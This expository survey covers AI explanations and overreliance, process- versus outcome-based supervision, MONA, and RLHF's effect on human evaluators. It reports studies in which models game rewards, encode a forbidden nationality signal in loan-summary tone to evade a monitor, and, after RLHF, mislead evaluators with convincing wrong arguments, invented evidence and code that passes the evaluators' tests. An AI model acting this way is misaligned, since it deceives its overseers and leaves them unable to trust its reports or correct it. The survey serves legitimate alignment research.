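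Gor and colleagues define overreliance as a team giving up a right answer for a wrong one from an AI, and underreliance as a team failing to adopt a right answer from an AI after getting the question wrong. Teams overrelied on the AI in 1.7% of the cases where they had been right and underrelied in 3.9% of the cases where they could have corrected a mistake. But these averages include many easy decisions. Teams that were right gave up their answer in 12.9% of the 62 cases where neither AI agreed with them. Teams that were wrong failed to switch in 64.5% of the 31 cases where one AI repeated their answer and the other had the right one.

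The researchers then tested how well each of 57 features of the explanations, by itself, predicted whether the AI was right and which of two explanations a team would choose. The best predictors of a right answer included how well the explanation showed an understanding of the question (76% of predictions correct) and how coherent its reasoning was (72%). These features were poor predictors of what teams chose. Teams tended to choose explanations that contained quotation marks (70%), were close in meaning to the question (66%) or repeated its words (63%). Citing specific clues from the question as evidence was the only feature among the best predictors of both the AI's accuracy and the teams' choices.

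These results suggest that even experts are drawn to superficial features, but the evidence has two weaknesses. GPT-4o rated the explanations for understanding and coherence, and it may have rated an explanation higher because the answer was right. A person who doesn't know the answer couldn't judge coherence that way. The results are also correlational, so the quotation marks may not have persuaded anyone. When teams changed their answers, they mostly relied on agreement between the two AI systems (54.8% of decisions) or on their own knowledge (35.0%), and cited an explanation in only 4.4%.

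Knowing or believing a conclusion can also make people less critical of the argument for it. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports that people who agreed with a model's verdict and trusted it more were less likely to notice flaws in its reasoning. The causation could run either way, since someone who misses a flaw has no reason to lose trust.

### When explanations reduce overreliance

Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that people often ignore explanations because checking them takes too much effort. They tested this in five studies in which 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right about 80% of the time. Some people also saw its route highlighted on the maze, and whenever the AI was wrong, that route went through a wall.

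In small and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions. In large mazes, which take a long time to solve alone, it reduced overreliance. Written directions ("left, up, right") for the same kind of route were much harder to check and worked no better than no explanation. When the route turned blue after passing through a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, though only 15 people saw this version. People also overrelied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

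These results show that overreliance isn't inevitable, but not that ordinary explanations will reduce it, because every wrong route contained a visible mistake, such as a line through a wall. A language model's argument for a wrong diagnosis may not contain a mistake that obvious.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which ordinary explanations did much less well. The researchers asked 308 people eight factual questions, chosen because most people get them wrong. Participants saw a language model's answer to each question and didn't know that half of these answers were wrong. Some answers included an explanation, links to sources or both. The last two columns of the table show how often people would be right, by the formula above, if the model were right 50% of the time, as in the experiment, or 90% of the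 time. The 90% figures are calculated as if people would still follow right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment.

| What came with the answer | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | People's accuracy, model right 50% | People's accuracy, model right 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
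| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people follow both right and wrong answers more often. Even without an explanation, people followed wrong answers more often than right ones, because the wrong answers to these questions seem more plausible. Explanations also made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. Among those who got a wrong answer without sources, 28% wanted to ask one if the answer had an explanation, compared with 65% if it didn't.

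Sources made people follow right answers more often and wrong answers less often, partly because the links were real and mostly accurate, which isn't true of every chatbot's sources. Of the 308 people, 189 never clicked on a link. When the model was wrong, people who clicked found the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with.

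Some explanations contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, along with population figures of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People still followed wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it didn't. Only three explanations had contradictions, and their questions may have differed in other ways.

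### Why the results differ

Seeing the reasoning reduces overreliance when a mistake shows up in it and spotting that mistake takes the reader less effort than solving the problem alone. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) gives a similar rule, based partly on Vasconcelos and colleagues' work: explanations help only if people can check the answer, and people check only if checking takes little enough effort.

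| Study | What people saw | Could they easily spot a mistake? | Effect on following wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasconcelos and colleagues | Highlighted route in a large maze | Yes | Less |
| Vasconcelos and colleagues | Written directions in a large maze | No | No clear change |
| Kim and colleagues | Explanation that contradicts itself | Yes | Less than with a consistent explanation |
| Kim and colleagues | Explanations in general | Usually not | More |
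| Bansal and colleagues | Written argument for a logic answer | No, checking it was hard work | More |
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | Formula for apartment prices | Only with a warning | More in two experiments; no difference with a warning |
| Chen, Gao and Liang | Reasoning about a candidate | No, the AI lacked a fact | More agreement overall |

In the hiring experiment, the AI's reasoning could be sound given the two scores it had. Its mistakes came from not having a third score, so reading the argument more carefully wouldn't have exposed them. Participants had to ask how the third score would change the decision, and a good argument based on the other two may have distracted them from that question.

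The rule fits these experiments well, but only Vasconcelos and colleagues deliberately varied how hard it was to check an explanation. They had expected highlighted routes to help in medium mazes too, but the routes did not help there. Effort also can't explain everything. If people simply ignored explanations that were hard to check, those explanations would make no difference, as with the written directions, but in other experiments they made people accept more wrong advice. People seem to treat the presence of an explanation as a sign that the advisor knows what it is doing, much as the German participants rated a refusal as fairer when it came with an empty reason.

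This is a particular problem for long reasoning written by language models. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people looking for errors in such reasoning complained that it was long, repeated itself and jumped between steps. Some had to search the web to check a single step. Highlighting parts of the reasoning may not solve this. *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought, a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust* (2026) cites research in which highlights helped people recognise right answers but also made wrong ones more persuasive.

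Even an easy check may not be worth the effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues paid people $4 for about 20 minutes, or 20 cents a minute. If the AI is wrong 20% of the time and a correct answer earns 50 cents, a check that always finds the correct answer is worth 10 cents on average, or half a minute's pay. If a correct answer earns one cent, the check is worth about half a second's pay. If the AI is wrong only 2% of the time, the check is worth three seconds' pay even with the 50-cent reward. People therefore have less reason to check a better advisor, so they may follow a larger share of its wrong advice even as they make fewer mistakes overall.

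## How process-based and outcome-based supervision work

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers can improve it by letting it attempt tasks, scoring the attempts and making the high-scoring ones more likely. This is called reinforcement learning, and the score is called the reward. Developers can reward an attempt for its result or for the steps that led to it. In an early comparison on school maths, a model trained on results gave nearly as many right answers as one trained on steps, but more of its right answers came from faulty reasoning. Rewarding results has since become common for tasks that a computer can check. The main safety argument for rewarding steps applies to tasks where success is hard to measure or easy to fake.

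### One problem, scored both ways

A patient has 30 tablets and takes 2 tablets twice a day. How many are left after 5 days? The answer is 10. Suppose a model makes three attempts at this problem.

| | Attempt A | Attempt B | Attempt C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 2 tablets × 2 times = 4 a day | 2 tablets + 2 times = 4 a day | 2 tablets × 2 times = 4 a day |
| Step 2 | 4 × 5 = 20 | 4 × 5 = 20 | 4 × 5 = 20 |
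| Step 3 | 30 − 20 = 10 | 30 − 20 = 10 | 30 − 20 = 15 |

Attempt B reaches the right answer by a wrong step. Adding a number of tablets to a number of times makes no sense, and it works here only because 2 + 2 happens to equal 2 × 2. Attempt C is sound except for an error in the last subtraction.

In outcome-based training, a program looks only at the final answer:

R(outcome) = 1 if the final answer is correct, 0 if it isn't

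Attempts A and B earn a reward of 1, and attempt C earns 0. The training algorithm then compares the attempts. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) defines an attempt's advantage as its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Here the average is 0.67 and the standard deviation is 0.47, so A and B each have an advantage of +0.71 and C has −1.41. Training makes A and B more likely and C less likely.

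Outcome supervision therefore reinforces the meaningless addition as much as the correct multiplication, and it discourages C's two sound steps because of C's mistake. If the next patient takes 3 tablets 4 times a day, a model that adds will get 7 a day instead of 12 and receive no reward. Outcome rewards discourage this habit only when it leads to a wrong answer.

In process-based training, a judge scores the steps of a solution. The judge can be a person but is usually a process reward model, a second model trained to predict whether people would call a step correct. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), the model being trained writes 96 versions of the first step, and the reward model picks the best. The model then writes 96 versions of the next step, and the process repeats until it reaches an answer. The model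 then trains on the chosen steps. On the tablet problem, a good judge would pick the multiplication over the addition without checking what answer either one led to.

Developers can also score a finished attempt by combining the scores of its steps, r₁ to r_T. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the process reward as a sum. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, tried multiplying the scores and taking the lowest one:

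R(sum) = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

R(product) = r₁ × r₂ × … × r_T

R(minimum) = the lowest of r₁, r₂, …, r_T

If each score is the judge's estimate of the chance that a step is correct, the product of the scores estimates the chance that every step is correct. The scores below are invented. The judge gives 0.95 to each step it rates as sound, 0.10 to B's addition and 0.05 to C's slip.

| Attempt | Outcome reward | Step scores | Sum | Product | Minimum |
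|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: sound throughout | 1 | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 2.85 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| B: right answer, wrong step | 1 | 0.10, 0.95, 0.95 | 2.00 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| C: late slip | 0 | 0.95, 0.95, 0.05 | 1.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

All three formulas put A first and B close to C. But the sum can reward padding, since one more true but useless sentence would raise C's sum to 2.90, above A's. The product slightly penalises extra steps instead. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) warns that process feedback can produce overlong reasoning unless developers add an overall constraint.

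Developers can apply each score to its own step instead of combining the scores, so that training encourages C's first two steps and discourages only the third. An outcome reward shows that something in C went wrong but doesn't identify the step.

### The argument for supervising process

In Ought's 2022 essay, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun give two main reasons to supervise process. The first is that many important tasks don't produce outcomes soon enough to train a model on them. For example, nobody can quickly score a forecast of a vaccine's effects over several decades. People already trust some work of this kind because of how it was done. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, not because they had watched similar telescopes unfold in space.

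Stuhlmüller and Byun propose breaking long tasks into short steps that each make sense on their own. To find out whether iron supplements would help somebody, a model could search for papers, check whether each one reports a randomised trial on similar people, discard the weak ones and summarise the rest. People could demonstrate or rate each step without knowing whether the supplements worked.

Their other reason is safety. A measure of success usually captures whether things seem good, which can differ from whether they are. If a capable model can raise the measure more easily by corrupting a sensor than by doing the task, training on the measure will eventually reward it for corrupting the sensor. Uesato and colleagues give the example of an assistant rewarded for users' overall satisfaction, which might steer users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead rate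 each action by itself, a later change in users' preferences adds nothing to the reward for the action that caused it.

Process supervision removes the reward for tampering with a result, but the assistant could still gain by making its actions look better to the raters than they are. The next section describes what happens when training rewards models for approval.

### Objections to Ought's argument

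One objection to process supervision is that it makes models perform worse. Stuhlmüller and Byun largely accept this, writing that developers can almost always do better on any single measure by training the whole system on it. Systems trained as a whole replaced earlier vision and language programs, which were built from separate parts.

If so, competition will push developers towards outcomes. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* suggests that a process-based system could resist this, because one part of it could reject any change that made other parts harder to understand. In a comment on the essay, Ivan Vendrov asks why the people maintaining the system would include such a rule when they face strong pressure to optimise the overall result. He is more hopeful that lower costs will lead developers to keep the parts separate. For example, a company building a robotic arm may save money by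 combining a ready-made vision network with a ready-made movement network instead of training one large network. However, people might not understand what happens inside either of them.

Outcomes can also influence a process-based system by determining which approved step it takes. In an intermediate version of Ought's business advisor, the model proposes decisions that look good to a human in advance, and a black-box predictor of long-term results chooses among those that look equally good. Suppose ten product plans pass the review and one of them would inflate the recorded sales in a way the reviewers missed. The predictor will tend to pick that plan because it selects for high sales figures.

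Vendrov also doubts that a complex process is easier to make safe. He thinks he could better predict the behaviour of a system trained for a known outcome in a known environment than that of an equally capable program with thousands of lines of human-written code. He concludes that scarce human supervision may be better used to define the outcome more carefully. This is plausible for a warehouse robot, but it doesn't help with the vaccine forecast.

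Another worry is that the visible steps aren't the whole process. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes his initial objection that each step a model prints is the outcome of hidden processing, which makes calling the method process-based "almost a shell game". Uesato and colleagues likewise caution that written reasoning doesn't necessarily represent a model's internal reasoning. In practice, developers supervise what the model writes or does, which doesn't guarantee that its stated reasoning matches its internal reasoning, just as a bank's letter to a rejected borrower may not give the real reasons for the decision.

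### Right answers with wrong steps

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind published the first comprehensive comparison of the two methods on a language task. They used GSM8K, a set of maths word problems for schoolchildren, and measured two kinds of error. Final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong answer. Trace error is the share of right answers that come with at least one wrong step. For example, in one problem a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. The model correctly answered that he uses 12 masks in two days, but wrote in one step that he "goes out 6 face masks every day".

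The most outcome-based model saw five worked examples and then trained on those of its own attempts that reached the right final answer. The most process-based model learned to imitate solutions written by people. Each model wrote 96 solutions to each test problem, and the researchers selected one by majority vote on the answer or with the help of a reward model. They tested both process reward models and outcome reward models, which learn to predict whether the final answer will be right.

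| Training | Method of selection | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Right final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Reinforcement learning with an outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
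| Human solutions, then reinforcement learning with a process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

When answers were chosen by majority vote, the model trained on right answers and the model trained on human solutions differed by only 1.2 percentage points in final-answer error. But on 1,000 problems, the first would give about 151 right answers with faulty reasoning, compared with 89 for the second. Anyone who checked only the answers would miss all of these mistakes. These counts are rough estimates, because raters examined 200 answers per model and often disagreed. For the model trained on right answers, the rate of faulty reasoning was 7.9% if both raters had to find a mistake and 31.7% if one was enough.

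Training on right answers also needed far less human-supplied text, at most four tokens (pieces of text, such as short words or digits) per question, compared with hundreds for the written solutions.

The outcome reward model had learned only from final answers, yet its verdicts matched people's labels of the steps 85% of the time and the final-answer labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer. This would explain why reinforcement learning with an outcome reward model reduced trace error from 12.4% to 5.5%.

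They warn that the result may not carry over to other fields. A wrong step in a maths problem rarely leads to the right answer, so rewarding answers indirectly rewards good steps. But in a customer service chat, manipulating the user may be the quickest way to get a high rating.

### Labelling 800,000 steps

In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison with harder problems, a stronger model based on GPT-4 and many more labels. They hired people to mark the steps of each solution as positive, neutral or negative, stopping at the first negative step. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

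The researchers then had a model write 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems and let a reward model pick one per problem. The process reward model picked a correct solution 78.2% of the time, well above the rates for the outcome reward model and a majority vote. Scoring solutions with the minimum instead of the product lowered its rate only slightly, to 77.6%. The researchers also used 234 questions from recent US exams in maths, physics and chemistry, with 100 solutions to each. On these, the process reward model was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote.

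The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison with smaller models. They used their best process reward model in place of human labellers and trained the small reward models on the same solutions. Process supervision beat outcome supervision at every amount of data. Part of the advantage came from solutions like attempt B. Outcome reward models did better when the labelling model marked a solution correct only if every step was sound than when they were trained by checking final answers.

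Safer methods often reduce performance, which researchers call an alignment tax. Lightman and colleagues describe their result as a negative alignment tax because process supervision, which they consider safer, also produced more correct answers. This directly answers the objection about performance, but only to a limited extent. They trained reward models but did not use them to train the model that wrote the solutions. Their method also relied partly on outcomes, because they mostly gave labellers convincing solutions with wrong final answers and let them see the correct answers.

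Their process reward model could also miss errors. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag containing the same five balls, all of different colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The task is to find the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. The reward model did not flag the mistake in a solution that counted five favourable cases out of 30, one for each colour. There are ten, because Bob has two balls of the colour that Alice gave him and can return either.

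A few errors like this matter little when a reward model picks from a fixed set of solutions, but they matter more in reinforcement learning, where training keeps changing the model to produce more of whatever the reward model scores highly, including solutions it scores highly by mistake.

### Why DeepSeek rewarded answers

*DeepSeek-R1* describes one of the most influential uses of outcome rewards. DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero with two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct answer and one for putting its reasoning between the right markers. A program checked maths answers against known ones and ran tests on code. Nobody judged the reasoning, partly because DeepSeek suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. On the 2024 AIME, a US maths competition, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, well above the average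 human competitor's.

DeepSeek also tried process reward models and gave three reasons for setting them aside. First, it is hard to define a step outside a few fields. Second, it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, because models may label steps badly and people can't label enough of them. Third, using a learned judge can lead to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what its developers wanted. Retraining the judge to prevent this takes more computing power and complicates the work.

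These are a developer's reasons, not results from a controlled comparison, and DeepSeek adds that its failure doesn't show that the method can't work. DeepSeek's reasons are compatible with Lightman and colleagues' results. It agrees that process reward models are good at choosing among finished answers, but it found their benefits in large-scale training too small to justify the extra computation.

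DeepSeek still used approval in some of its training. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek first trained on thousands of examples of readable reasoning, then added a reward for staying in one language, which slightly reduced performance. For questions without a checkable answer, it used reward models trained to predict which response is more helpful or whether a response is safe. It used these preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because longer training with them could lead to reward hacking. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary that users see, not the reasoning.

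A theoretical result has since weakened one argument for step labels. Researchers had widely assumed that learning from outcomes is fundamentally harder than learning from step labels, because a single score has to cover a long chain of steps. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that reinforcement learning from outcomes is statistically no harder, under standard assumptions about how well the data cover the possible attempts. The theorem concerns how much data a model needs to earn high rewards. It doesn't imply that the model's steps will be sound or that the reward measures what people want.

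### Steps that succeed and steps that people approve

Because human labels are expensive, researchers have looked for ways to score steps automatically. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes a widely used method. The model finishes the problem many times from a given step, and the step's score is the share of those continuations that reach the right answer.

On the tablet problem, this can give very different scores from a person's. Attempt B's addition produces the right number, 4 tablets a day, so the model can finish the problem from there as easily as from A's multiplication. Another attempt might begin with a sound plan, listing all ten doses one by one, but the model may often lose count. The success rates below are invented.

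| First step | Would a person approve it? | Continuations that reach the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply 2 tablets by 2 times | Yes | 9 of 10 |
| Add 2 tablets to 2 times | No | 9 of 10 |
| List all ten doses one by one | Yes | 4 of 10 |

Researchers call both kinds of score process rewards, but a score based on continuations is an outcome reward spread over the steps. It can speed up learning by identifying which steps help, but it also gives a high score to any step that helps to fool the final check. *VersaPRM* (2025) uses a rule closer to approval, under which a step can be good even if it leads in the wrong direction, provided it is correct, easy to verify and a logical thing to try. Only a reward based on approval of the step itself, whatever happens afterwards, is process supervision in Ought's safety sense.

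Work from 2026 often combines process-based and outcome-based supervision. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) trains a judge on a small number of step labels and many final-answer labels. Other work extends step-by-step judging beyond maths. *PRO-Step* (2026) applies it to answers based on retrieved documents, and *BioPRM* (2026) applies it to laboratory protocols. A step in a retrieval task has to be both logical and supported by the documents, so there is more to judge than in arithmetic.

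When an AI agent acts on a computer or in the world, it is often unclear whether a single action was correct. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that researchers therefore estimate an action's value from its eventual outcome, which brings back the problem that process supervision was meant to avoid. It proposes fixed checks that a program can run on each step, such as whether the output has the required form. A model can't pass such a check just by sounding convincing, but many bad decisions would pass it. *VeriGate* (2026) argues that learned judges help models learn from their steps but are too easy to exploit to serve as the main reward.

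### Approving plans in advance

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to keep outcomes from shaping a model's earlier steps. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours steps that lead to high rewards later:

value of a step = its immediate reward + the rewards expected from all later steps

MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's judgment, made in advance, of how useful the step will be:

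value of a step = its immediate reward + the overseer's approval

The overseer judges each step by its expected long-term effects, but training doesn't credit the step for rewards that come later. A model can still learn long plans, as long as the overseer can see why each step is a good idea. Training doesn't reinforce a step whose only benefit is a later reward that the overseer didn't foresee.

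In one test, researchers had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash assess invented loan applications in two steps. The model first rewrote the application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected them based only on the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewritten text. The researchers had biased the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time.

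With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hide its use of nationality from the monitor by encoding the decision in the tone of the summary. It scored higher than it could have without using nationality, and the monitor almost never penalised it. One application came from a teacher who earned $61,468 a year, spent $61,113 and wanted to borrow $5,000. When the teacher was Welsh, a nationality favoured in the data, the summary mentioned a "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed only the nationality, to English, it mentioned "very little disposable income" instead.

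A simplified calculation shows why ordinary training can produce the code. Suppose an honest summary leads to the right decision 70% of the time and a coded one 100% of the time, and the monitor penalises neither. Ordinary training rewards the summary for the later decision, so an honest summary receives 0.7 on average and a coded one receives 1. Under MONA, both receive 0, so training gives the model no reason to develop the code. In the experiment, the model trained with MONA did about as well as it could without using nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality did not affect its performance.

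The experiment is better evidence for short-sighted training than for approval. When the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that it encouraged mentions of nationality, the results were much the same. MONA also still used outcomes, since it rewarded the decision for being correct but didn't apply that reward to the summary.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested approval that depended on results. They had a fixed copy of the model make the decision from each summary and used the copy's score as the approval, and the code reappeared. An overseer who consulted a prediction market could have a similar problem, because traders might notice the code, expect a good decision and rate the summary highly. For MONA to work, approval has to depend on whether a step seems good to the overseer, not on its results.

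MONA doesn't stop a model from cheating within a single step, for example by telling users what they want to hear. It also rules out good strategies that nobody understands in advance. In a 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program played a move that baffled experts but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer wouldn't have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA is probably unnecessary for current systems and recommend better monitoring first. They intend it for future models whose plans people can't reliably evaluate.

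Byrnes, who analysed a similar proposal in 2023, thinks the loss of capability could be much greater. In that version, a model may think unobserved for hours in a sealed environment before proposing an action, and auditors sometimes rate the proposal before anyone carries it out. He agrees that this avoids rewarding a model for small, unnoticed grabs for power, but he suspects that a very advanced AI trained this way might be unable to do anything significant. His view assumes that such an AI would learn much as a human brain does, and he says it might not apply to language models.

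The evidence on MONA so far comes from small tests. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced MONA's result in another of the original environments, a simple grid in which an agent can block a camera to collect a reward twice. It also began to test approval from learned judges. It is still unclear how far approval can draw on outcomes before the protection fails.

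## What happens when models are trained to have their reasoning approved

When developers reward a model for reasoning that reviewers approve of, the reasoning people accept, the reasoning that is correct, and the reasoning that produced the answer can all differ. In an early experiment, training for approval made wrong answers more convincing and barely improved accuracy, though critics blame much of this on a judge that lacked the information to recognise a right answer. Training a model to write solutions that people can check has made it less accurate. Models' written reasoning also often omits things that influenced their answers, and rewarding correct answers doesn't reliably fix this.

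Suppose a model takes a pharmacy exam and the exam file happens to include the answer key. The model copies a dose from the key and writes a textbook argument for it. Every step is correct and a pharmacist would accept the argument, but the model didn't use it to reach the answer. If the key contains a misprint, the model may argue just as fluently for a dangerous dose, and a busy pharmacist may accept that too.

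### More approval, less reliability

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 800 are right. Reviewers read the reasoning and approve 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Developers then train the model for approval. It becomes no more accurate, but its wrong answers become more convincing, and reviewers now approve 70% of them.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
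| Right answers approved | 720 of 800 | 720 of 800 |
| Wrong answers approved | 80 of 200 | 140 of 200 |
| All approved answers | 800 | 860 |
| Approved answers that are right | 90% | 84% |
| Rejected answers that are right | 40% | 57% |

A developer who tracks only approval will count the 60 additional approved answers as an improvement, even though all of them are wrong. Rejections also become less useful for spotting errors, because a rejected answer was probably wrong before training but is probably right afterwards.

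Training might also make the model more accurate, which could make up for the damage. If p is the share of answers that are right, and reviewers approve answers at the new rates, then:

P(right | approved) = 0.9p / (0.9p + 0.7(1 − p))

The model's accuracy, p, would have to rise from 80% to 87.5% just to make an approved answer 90% reliable again.

### Evaluators before and after training

A common way to train models for approval is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model trained on people's ratings or comparisons of answers provides the reward. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) measures how this training affects the people who check the answers.

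In two of their three setups, a model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. These two setups differed in which human verdicts the reward model had learned from. The researchers gave 35 evaluators three minutes per question to decide which option was right. In the third setup, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests on it. The model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests in the benchmark, because people checking code tend to write simple tests.

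| Setup | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely changed. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the increase. An error rate of 58.5% is worse than the 50% expected from guessing at random between two options.

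After training, the models' arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more convincing. Their incorrect programs were harder to read and could pass every test an evaluator wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the program the model had written before training. Evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so they hadn't become careless. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead of approval, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

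Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in their ICLR blog post, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, that flaws in the setup explain much of the result. The reward model was not given the passages, so it could reward arguments only for sounding right. The model being trained was given just the start of each passage, which in about 87% of cases wasn't enough to answer the question. When they gave both models the full text, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance.

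They corrected only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the human study. They also found shortened inputs in the programming task, but would be somewhat surprised if these explained most of the effect. Wen and colleagues reply in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, another version of the post, that they withheld the passages from the reward model to imitate real reviewers, who don't have time to check a long document either. That is a good reason to study poorly informed judges, but the original paper presented its setup as standard practice. The corrected experiment suggests that training for approval can make a model much more accurate if the judge can recognise a right answer.

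Later studies have found other weaknesses in approval. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), more than 80% of a model's responses earned the top rating after RLHF. On one of the paper's benchmarks, the model also made more unverified claims and used more empty rhetoric, weasel words and paltering (misleading people with true statements). The top ratings measured satisfaction, not how often people believed something false.

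People may not have firm preferences for a model to learn. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's choices between texts, and they missed 91% of the swaps. AI judges noticed nearly all swaps when they could see their earlier reasoning, but missed more than half when Wu removed it. Wu also found that corrupting between a sixth and a third of the labels used to train reward models halved the strength of the reward signal but hardly changed the results of the standard accuracy test, so a developer who relied on that test could miss the problem.

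### The cost of making answers easy to check

Developers can reward reasoning that a weaker judge can check, instead of reasoning that people like. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, call this quality legibility. They first trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school maths, rewarding only correct answers. The model became very accurate, but it began to solve each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors given 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate.

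The researchers then trained two models against each other. A small verifier learned to predict whether a solution was correct, and a much larger prover wrote solutions in either a helpful or a "sneaky" role. The reward was highest for correct solutions that convinced the verifier in the helpful role, and for wrong solutions that convinced it in the sneaky role. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on data that included the latest solutions, so that it learned from the wrong solutions that had fooled the previous one.

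Over the rounds, the helpful solutions became more accurate, and contractors judged them faster and more reliably. By the end, they were as easy to check as the original model's solutions and more often right. The model was still less accurate than the one trained only for correct answers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts their accuracy at 60% and 80%, respectively.

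Whether being able to check a model's answers is worth the lower accuracy depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose people can spot every wrong answer from the checkable model and none from the other one. They would use 600 right answers from the checkable model and discard the rest, but they would use 800 right answers and 200 wrong ones from the other. Even under these generous assumptions, the checkable model is better only if using a wrong answer does more harm than using a right one does good. That may well be true of drug doses, but probably not of film recommendations.

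The loss of accuracy may be avoidable. Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting one model reason freely and training another to turn the result into something people can check. Kim and Lee tried this with a small model that was right 57.0% of the time. Their "translator" rewrote its solutions with 56.9% accuracy, while a model trained in the ordinary game reached 22.3%. They didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check, and they note that the ordinary game might have done better if its model had been able to reason before writing its proof.

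A translation also doesn't show how the first model reached its answer. Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it ends in the same answer, a much weaker standard than matching the reasoning behind it. This hardly matters for a maths problem, because a reader who can check the proof doesn't need to know how the model found it. But if a model rejected a loan because of the applicant's nationality, a translator could write a sound financial case for the same decision.

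### The reasoning that trains models best

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, found that models learned best from the reasoning that people found least clear. There would be less of a conflict if models learned best from the clearest reasoning. The researchers trained four small models to answer questions about events that overlap in time, using right answers paired with one of four kinds of reasoning. They also asked 25 people to rate each kind.

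| Reasoning used for training | "I could follow each step" (out of 5) | Mental demand | Accuracy of the trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1's own reasoning | 3.46 | 4.65 | Highest for three of the four |
| Summary of R1's reasoning | 4.54 | 2.87 | In between |
| Explanation written afterwards | 4.28 | 2.92 | In between |
| Correct steps generated by a program | 4.84 | 2.31 | Lowest |

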